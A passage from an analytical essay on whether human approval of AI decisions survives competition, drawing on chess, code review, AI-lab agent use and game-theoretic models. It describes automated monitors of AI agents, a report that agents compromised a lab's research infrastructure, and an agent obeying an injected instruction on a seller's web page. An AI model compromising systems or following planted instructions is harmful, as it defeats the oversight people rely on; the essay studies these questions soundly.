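But the married couple Vasik and Iweta Rajlich won the final three weeks later, and the 32-processor machine came sixth, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Teams that included people also won the last two tournaments of the series. The machine's operator had blamed its poor result in an earlier final partly on software bugs in the endgame.

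Kenneth Regan, who studies computer chess, compared the quality of moves rather than game results in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and about as many by engines alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they played that engine's top-rated move, but slightly less than an even share of the top places when ranked by the size of their errors. However, many freestyle entrants were engines playing alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the people added.

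By 2013, members of a computer chess forum doubted that people still helped engines in 90-minute games. Cowen thought that the best teams of people and engines had been better than engines alone at that pace in about 2008, and that people could still add something with a day per move. In games lasting 30 or 60 seconds, people had added nothing for some time. In a 2017 tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine came first and the best team that included a person came third.

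The year 2007 looks several years too early as the date when people stopped being useful. Branwen's 2015 essay gave a range of 2011 to 2020, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Branwen's narrower claim, that human mistakes were deciding more games by 2007, could still be correct. A team can lose games through its human member's mistakes and still be stronger overall than the engine alone, if the person prevents more losses than they cause.

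### Correspondence chess, with days for each move

If people only needed more time, they should have stayed valuable in correspondence chess. The results suggest that they kept some value for longer there and then lost most of it. The share of drawn games in world championship finals, calculated from records published by CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, rose as follows:

| World championship final | Years | Games drawn |
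|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

Even the last of these figures makes the 32nd final look more eventful than it was, because one player lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner, out of 136 played. The other 16 players drew 116 of the 120 games they played against each other.

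The champion, Jon Edwards, won two games and drew fourteen. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the title in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. Members of a computer chess forum expected similar results in the next final. In November 2023, after 55 draws, one of them wrote in the thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that there might be only one win, because somebody would blunder when copying the engine's move. This is very close to the situation Branwen described, though it came more than a decade later and players have plenty of time to check their moves.

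Edwards still thinks people can contribute. One of his examples is an earlier game in which he reached a position from a well-known opening book. The book recommended castling, as did the engines of the time, because the line left White a pawn ahead. But each side would have had a queen and one bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours. Black could then permanently block the dark squares, making the extra pawn useless. Edwards saw this and played a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The engines hadn't searched far enough ahead to distinguish the two endgames.

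Edwards's example from the 2020 final is less encouraging. He spent more than 35 moves manoeuvring to force his opponent to advance a pawn one square, a sequence he said no computer would have found. The next part of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so he had to change plans. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves. Edwards has an obvious reason to believe in the human contribution, and his winning examples predate the current neural-network engines.

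A high draw rate doesn't prove that people contribute nothing. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a brilliant idea may improve a position without changing the result, and a better computer would have the same problem. But players compete for results, and when a good idea almost never wins a game while a mistake in copying a move can lose one, involving a person brings little benefit, even with five days per move.

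### How overriding a better player lowers the score

Suppose an AI gets a share A of its decisions right. A person reviews all of them, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share f of the right ones. Together they get this share right:

T = A + (1 − A) × c − A × f

The person helps only if (1 − A) × c is larger than A × f. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors left to correct and more right answers to spoil. Take a careful reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils only 2% of its right answers:

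| AI alone | Gain from corrections | Loss from spoiled answers | AI and reviewer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 13.5 points | 1.5 points | 85.0% |
| 90% | 5.0 points | 1.8 points | 93.2% |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | 97.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row but makes the results worse once the AI gets more than about 96% of its decisions right. In practice this could happen at a lower accuracy, because the errors that remain in a very good system are probably the hardest to spot.

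More time can help the reviewer. If careful study cut the share of spoiled answers from 2% to 0.2%, the reviewer would be useful until the AI reached about 99.6% accuracy. This fits the history of freestyle chess, where longer games kept people useful for longer, but not forever. Slowing everyone down, as batch auctions would do in stock markets, can therefore stop competitors from removing people to gain speed. But competitors will still remove people eventually if the AI decides better alone, because doing so gives better results at any pace.

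Reviewers could avoid doing harm by never overriding the AI, but the organisation would then be paying for reviews that never change a decision.

### Experiments outside chess

The best-known evidence on whether this pattern holds elsewhere is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a statistical summary of 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well they did together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's.

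Vaccaro and colleagues put all the results on one scale, Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The outcome depended heavily on who was stronger to begin with:

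| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing a text | +0.19 |

The result for creation tasks comes from only 34 measurements and could be due to chance, though the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work the person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

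One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks, and the results show the effect of relative skill. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When they had to identify birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the machine. If so, AI progress since 2023 will have moved many tasks from the first group in the table to the second.

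*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same experiments and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The typical participant got no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), and the difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 against −0.31).

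None of the experiments compared participants who received feedback with participants who didn't, so something else about these studies might explain the difference. Part of what participants learn may also be to defer to the AI. In three experiments with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had the information to judge it. That would stop them from overriding its right answers, but it wouldn't make them catch more of its wrong ones. Engines overtook chess players even though the players have had decades of practice and find out how every game ends.

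Medical diagnosis offers better evidence that people can still add value. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and models made different errors that partly cancelled out.

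A simple vote illustrates the effect. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, two doctors each answer it correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority will be right about 83% of the time, more often than the AI alone. The doctors give their own answers rather than approving or overriding the AI's. Freestyle players used disagreements between engines in a similar way.

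This advantage can also disappear. If the AI in the example improves to 95% and the doctors don't improve, the majority is right only 89% of the time. Giving the AI's vote more weight fixes this only if the weight is large enough that the AI always outvotes the two doctors.

### Goals, responsibility and players

In chess, it is unusually easy to tell when a human partner has started making the team worse. The rules fix the goal, every game produces a score, and a lost game harms nobody else. Hospitals often can't tell as clearly which of two decisions was better. A patient may have to choose between a longer life and milder side effects, and greater accuracy doesn't settle that choice. A hospital may also want a doctor to answer for the decision, even if the doctor's involvement slightly lowers measured accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that comparing a human-AI combination with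 a person alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

Even in chess, people still decide what the competition is for. The correspondence federation has looked for ways to make its events less predictable, including a new tiebreaker. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, one member describes a trial tournament that imposes openings on the players because nearly every game would otherwise be a draw. Outside correspondence chess, top players still compete without engine help. According to ChessBase's *Carlsen's 21st official world title* (2026), Magnus Carlsen won the 2026 world title in what is now called Freestyle Chess, a variant unrelated to the old computer-assisted tournaments. An engine would have played better moves, but the event exists to find the best human player.

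## Software and AI research: human review and persistence as the bottleneck

Correspondence chess players have days to check an engine's move. Programmers can also take their time over an AI agent's work, but agents now write more code than programmers can read carefully. In a typical software firm in 2026, the work goes roughly like this:

1. A person chooses a task, such as letting customers pay in a second currency.
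2. An agent reads the existing code, writes the change and runs automatic tests.
3. The agent submits the change as a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the firm's shared code.
4. A programmer reads the pull request and either asks for corrections or approves it.
5. The firm merges the change into the shared code and later releases it to customers.
6. A person looks at the result and decides what the agent should do next.

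A reviewer approves the work, and whoever picks the next task keeps it going. Both roles are easier to automate in software than in most other fields because a program can run the code and immediately report many errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats software engineering as an exception for this reason and contrasts it with law, where a qualified person has to judge the result.

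### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from the company, which it does not name.

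The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed in the same months for developers whose AI use stayed the same. They estimate that AI increased output 1.46-fold, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

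Review did not keep up. The company had more developers by the end, and the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. Applying the reported shares to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 gives roughly these numbers:

| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
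| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, an increase only slightly larger than the growth in the number of reviewers. Of the 210 additional pull requests, only about 26 received a written human comment. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began letting software approve some changes by itself.

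The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. This looks more like reviewers running out of time than code getting better, though a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong.

Careful review didn't get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest 10% of pull requests with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank again only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

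The share of changes that the company later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Perhaps the skipped human reviews would rarely have caught serious errors, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. But reverts are a crude measure, because they don't reveal undiscovered security flaws or code that will be hard to change in two years. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Code review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works, and a firm may not notice the loss of that knowledge until something breaks.

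This is one of the clearest cases of AI's speed displacing people from an approval step, but the study doesn't show that a faster rival forced the change. The immediate pressure came from a target that counted merged changes regardless of how well anyone had checked them. The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit developers' spending on it, so other firms may have changed less.

Elsewhere, AI review often still goes through a person. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 39% to 46% of developers used AI to draft review comments that a person then handled, while 13% to 23% let it comment by itself. Only 1% had no experience of AI review. Interviews suggested that teams had adopted AI review because the number of pull requests was growing.

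### Much more code, a few more releases

Merging more code does not necessarily give customers more new software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not show a matching rise.

By Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases only 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have taken up about 36% of the time behind each release. Even instant coding would then make releases only 1.56 times as frequent. This estimate is rough because a 180% increase is the top of the range, more activity isn't quite the same as more speed, and each release might contain more than before.

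The two studies are compatible, since He and colleagues had no release records and counted changes at an earlier stage. A firm can double the code it merges by removing reviewers, but testing, design or sales may still limit what reaches customers. Removing another reviewer also won't help if users don't want more software.

### How long agents keep going

An agent that can finish a long task alone depends less on human persistence. Researchers often measure this ability by how long the task would take a person rather than how long the agent runs. An agent might need 20 minutes for a task that takes a programmer four hours.

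The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November about its own researchers. In March, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them. By October, they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at.

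*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. A researcher might therefore leave an agent to monitor a training run overnight but still have to supervise it closely when it rewrites inference software.

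In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. It also said its agents could now carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also see rapid improvement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they report that it is becoming harder to measure what the models can do.

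Agents that need less prompting leave people with more to check. In October, OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers regularly ran at least four agents at once. A researcher who spent all of an eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

### What people still supply

People are doing less of the routine work that research depends on. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours where colleagues could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours. Agents also monitor experiments that a person would once have had to check and restart.

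Individual approval has shrunk even further. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published in September, describes how the company supervises its agents. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions. An automatic monitor checked actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent went to a person. People set up these systems, but they might never see a serious problem that the software ranks lower.

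The decisions left to humans are mostly about goals, quality and resources. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote.

Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. In one example, Claude found a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude also helped rate how automated each task was, so the figures warrant some caution.

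Scientists outside the AI companies seem to divide the work in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When the scientists developed a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise.

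People may not always be the ones who choose what to study. OpenAI's researchers credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained that agents had poor research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

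Human control over resources doesn't depend on people having better ideas than AI agents. A company can let an agent propose every experiment and still have a person decide which ones get thousands of expensive chips. That decision takes little time compared with a training run lasting weeks, so leaving it to a person barely slows research. If agents start requesting resources every few minutes, human approval will begin to slow the work, as code review does.

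### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

When Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" in 1983, the operators who were losing practice ran industrial processes.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents: "oversight degrades the overseer". Programmers who wrote their own code had to understand it to make it work, but they can approve an agent's code without understanding it and may lose the ability to judge later changes. New programmers may never acquire that ability. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests.

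Approval fatigue sets in faster than skill loss, sometimes during a single afternoon of permission requests. A night's sleep may cure it, whereas a programmer who has stopped writing code needs practice to recover. The evidence for fatigue is also better, because Anthropic measured the decline directly in its test with paid users, while much of the research on lost skills concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Nobody seems to have followed programmers for several years to see how well they can still review an agent's work.

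Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Another objection is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training AI on the approval of tired users may make the problem worse.

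Their remedies cover both the software and the way an organisation runs its reviews:

- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see what the agent recommends, so that the recommendation doesn't sway them.
- The agent completes a sensible unit of work and presents all the changes together instead of asking about each action.
- Managers plant known errors in the agent's output. A reviewer who misses them takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training.
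- Programmers regularly do some of their work without AI.
- Organisations limit long sessions, rotate reviewers and stop rewarding them for the volume they approve. The person who benefits from an approval doesn't give it.

Most of these measures take time, so a firm that cuts review to move faster has the same reason to skip them. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that users may dislike software that makes them think harder, and that tracking reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. Planting errors is among the easier options, and the company in He and colleagues' study could have used it to check whether reviewers who approved silently were still catching mistakes.

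### Models of a tired or hurried reviewer

If attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who starts out perfect and then tires. The chance that the reviewer judges the next action correctly is:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of actions the reviewer has checked, and C is the number they can handle before they tire. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, is right 60% of the time by the 45th, and is right 20% of the time from the 65th onwards.

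Turan combined this imaginary reviewer with an AI filter that scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The filter let low-scoring actions through and sent the rest to the reviewer. Sending more actions to the reviewer helped at first, then did harm:

| Actions before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
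|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a simulation and depends on the assumption that people tire in this way. Anthropic's test showed that real reviewers are far from perfect even when fresh. Still, the simulation gives a reason to remove some approvals even without competitive pressure, since people may catch more if the software asks them less often.

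Reviewers may also check less because they have too little to gain from checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who never tire and have no bias in favour of the machine. These workers weigh the effort of checking against the harm an error would do to them personally, which may be much less than the harm to their employer.

As a simplified example, suppose that checking an AI's output takes effort the worker values at $20 and catches half of the errors. An uncaught error costs the worker $100 and the employer $1,000. If the AI is wrong half the time, checking saves the worker an average of $25, so it is worth the effort. If the AI improves until it is wrong 30% of the time, checking saves the worker only $15, so they stop, even though each check would still save the employer an average of $150.

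The worker switches abruptly from checking everything when the error rate is just above 40% to checking nothing when it is just below. In the full model, small differences in how well workers can check also lead to very different behaviour. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that breaks and better displays won't be enough if an employer pays people for finished work and lets the consequences of mistakes fall on somebody else.

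### The race between AI developers

Companies that build AI have an extra reason to shorten review, because a better model can help them build the next one sooner. A month lost on one model could delay all the later ones. In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would in theory give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents.

Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up the whole process. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and saw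 no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

If that is right, the remaining human steps haven't yet cancelled out the gains from faster agents. But the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to progress in research where people have to decide what counts as a good result. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

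Faster output has already created problems for reviewers. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and it revised fourteen others.

A serious incident can lead a company to slow down despite pressure for speed, as CrowdStrike's staged updates show. OpenAI also slowed down in July, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of the system and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it added safeguards. Another restriction in August had a more limited effect. OpenAI moved work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. But researchers gave more computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction.

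### Proposals to slow the race

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to get ahead, so several proposals would slow all companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slowdown that month.

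Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out more specific legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would delay the step where AI speeds up its own development, and give people time to find problems in the new model before it affects its successors.

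Such a wait causes a greater relative slowdown as research speeds up. If a new model takes 180 days to build and all work stops for 90 days, the cycle becomes 1.5 times as long. If AI cuts the building time to 60 days, the same wait makes the cycle 2.5 times as long. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. But companies would have a growing incentive to avoid the rule, perhaps by arguing that a new model wasn't "much stronger". METR's difficulty in measuring capabilities suggests that such a dispute could be hard to settle.

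Critics also question the companies' motives. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The objection is partly right about required assessments and evaluators, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one. It applies less to the waiting period, since delaying the strongest models would hurt the leaders most and give others time to catch up. Companies might still welcome a rule that restrains their closest rivals.

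Antitrust law raises a different problem, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. In September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

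A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid some of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. But it wouldn't bind developers in other countries, which is one reason the employees asked for an international effort in their letter.

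## What decides whether human approval survives competition

Like AI companies that would fall behind if they waited alone, other rivals can end up removing human approval even if they would all prefer to keep it. A simple game shows when that happens.

### Two rivals, one choice

Two firms use AI for the same work, and each either keeps human approval or removes it. Two numbers decide the outcome:

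- *s* is the value of being the only fast firm. The fast firm gains s and the slow firm loses s. If both are equally fast, neither gains anything.
- *e* is the expected cost of a firm's errors when nobody reviews the AI's work. Assume for now that reviewers would have caught all of them.

Firm A's result depends on both choices:

| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 0 | −s |
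| **A removes approval** | s − e | −e |

If B keeps approval, A does better by removing it when s − e > 0. If B removes approval, A does better by removing it too when −e > −s. Both conditions simplify to s > e, so when s exceeds e, each firm does better by removing approval, whatever the other does. Both firms then end up at −e, although they would have had 0 if both had kept approval. When e exceeds s, each firm does better by keeping approval, whatever the other does.

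Suppose s = 3 and e = 1. If only one firm removes approval, it gets 3 − 1 = 2 and its rival loses 3. The rival can cut its loss to 1 by removing approval too, but the first firm then also loses 1.

With s = 3 and e = 10, a firm that removes approval while its rival keeps it gets 3 − 10 = −7. The rival loses 3 by being slower, but it would lose 10 if it removed approval too, so it should keep approval.

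The version with s > e is a prisoner's dilemma, which firms that compete for years can sometimes escape. Suppose each firm keeps approval until the other removes it, and then removes it for good. Removing approval first earns a firm s − e once and −e in every later round. If the firm values each round at a fraction δ of the previous one, it gains nothing by removing approval first when δ is at least 1 − e/s, which is two-thirds in the first example.

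An agreement to keep human approval only works if each side can see what the other is doing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear treaties relied on physical measurements. Inspectors could tell a banned missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring neutron emissions. No comparable test exists for what an AI system will do, and verifying from outside that an officer had really considered a target before approving it would be at least as hard.

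### Harm and benefit to other people

Unreviewed errors can also hurt customers, bystanders or other investors. Let x be the harm each firm's errors do to them. Neither firm bears this harm, so it doesn't affect their choices. With s = 3, e = 1 and x = 10, both firms remove approval, each loses 1, and together they do 20 of harm to everyone else.

If a law makes each firm pay a share L of that harm, removing approval is profitable only when s > e + Lx. In this example, any L above 20% is enough to make the firms keep approval.

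Speed is also often useful in itself, whereas the game assumes it matters only relative to a rival, as in a race to reach a price first. If speed gives each firm an extra benefit b regardless of what the other does, both end up at b − e after removing approval. With b = 4 and e = 1, both are better off. For example, a company benefits from software that blocks malicious files quickly, without asking anyone, even if it has no competitors. So the removal of a human step doesn't by itself show that competition has trapped anyone.

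### Reviewing only some of the actions

Most organisations can also review some actions and let others through. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a formula for the expected cost per action:

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c_r is the cost of reviewing one action, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The number β measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. In one of the paper's examples, a purchasing agent reads a seller's web page containing an instruction to treat a competitor's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page once would have placed one bad order.

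If errors don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is all or nothing: review everything when h is greater than c_r, and otherwise review nothing. If they do spread, the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is

a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1.5 and harm at 0.3 times the cost of review, a* is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. (Darapaneni and colleagues describe the harm in this example as a third of the review cost, but that would give 0.67.) With harm at 0.8 times the cost of review, only 8% of actions should go unreviewed. Removing review entirely is cheapest only when the harm is at most a quarter of the review cost.

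Nobody has measured h or β in a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, so the numbers are only illustrations. But the formula shows how competition can push people out gradually. If customers leave for a faster rival while they wait for review, the lost sales are part of c_r, the cost of review. If this doubles c_r in the example where 8% of actions went unreviewed, the best share to leave unreviewed rises to 50%, even though nobody has decided to remove people altogether.

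Each review also delays other tasks in the queue, and *Queue & AI* (2026) counts that delay against the review. The delay can grow very quickly as reviewers get busier. Suppose reviews take six minutes on average, and both review times and job arrivals vary randomly. By the standard queueing formula, jobs wait an average of 24 minutes if eight arrive per hour and 54 minutes if nine do. An agent that submits jobs more quickly can therefore increase the delay from human review even without a faster competitor.

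The share of decisions that people review doesn't have to stay fixed. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found in two collections of records from AI agents that recent errors helped predict later ones. In the paper's simulation, letting a supervisor take control when the risk rose and hand it back later worked better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout. The simulation assumes that human checking stops errors from spreading, and one of the two tests on real records included only 52 errors. If the pattern holds, though, a company could let an agent work alone most of the time and require approval for a while after something goes wrong.

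### When a person makes the system worse

If human reviewers catch only a share k of the errors, removing them adds k × e to the firm's costs, so removal saves money when s > ke. With s = 3 and e = 10, this happens when reviewers catch less than 30% of the errors. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would be well below that threshold. Careless review therefore gives competing firms more reason to remove human approval, even when errors are very expensive.

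*READY or Not* (2026), an analysis of how companies can deploy agents reliably, also found that the assumed quality of human review limited the whole system's reliability more than the agents' own abilities did. When reviewers were right 80% of the time, no system that let an agent handle some cases alone could exceed 77.5% reliability.

k can even be negative. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn that a carelessly placed person may "create or compound system errors". They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice a weakness in the software and add a person, expecting to combine the strengths of both. They may instead get the weaknesses of both, with the person slowing the machine down but still having too little time to understand each case.

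One of their examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where staff let the water drop below the top of the reactor's core, which partly melted. An instrument had shown a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Another example is the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the automatic flight controls had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about them, which left the pilots' training materials without adequate information. Like the Patriot crews in Iraq, these operators had a poor understanding of what their machines were doing.

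More than forty government policies in the United States require some human involvement in automated decisions. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide why a person is in the loop and then regulate the whole system, including its displays, training and workload. They don't conclude that people should be removed. The person might be there to catch errors, to answer for the decision or to slow it down. Someone who catches no errors could still be useful for one of the other reasons, but the organisation shouldn't count on them as a safety check.

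### The cases compared

The table compares the cases on the factors that the game suggests should matter. Its entries are rough judgements, because almost nobody has measured s or e.

| Decision | What speed was worth | What errors cost, and whom | Could a rule or investment buy time? | What happened to human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stock orders | Nearly everything, because firms win by microseconds | Little per order, for the firm; a faulty program can ruin it and hurt other investors | Auctions would slow the race, but not enough for people to approve orders | Disappeared; people set strategies and limits |
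| Missile defence | Possibly the ship or base | The lives of friendly crews and civilians | Partly, with radar on aircraft | Often moved to rules and modes chosen before an attack |
| Drones in Ukraine | Less than being able to finish an attack after losing the link | The lives of people near the target | Yes, with fibre-optic cables or relays | Moved to the choice of target before the final approach |
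| Air strikes in Gaza and Iran | Mostly more targets per day | Mainly civilian lives | Yes, with more analysts or fewer targets | Became a formality in some strikes, by several accounts |
| Nuclear launch | Missiles in silos | Ruin for both countries and many others | Yes, with submarines | Stayed |
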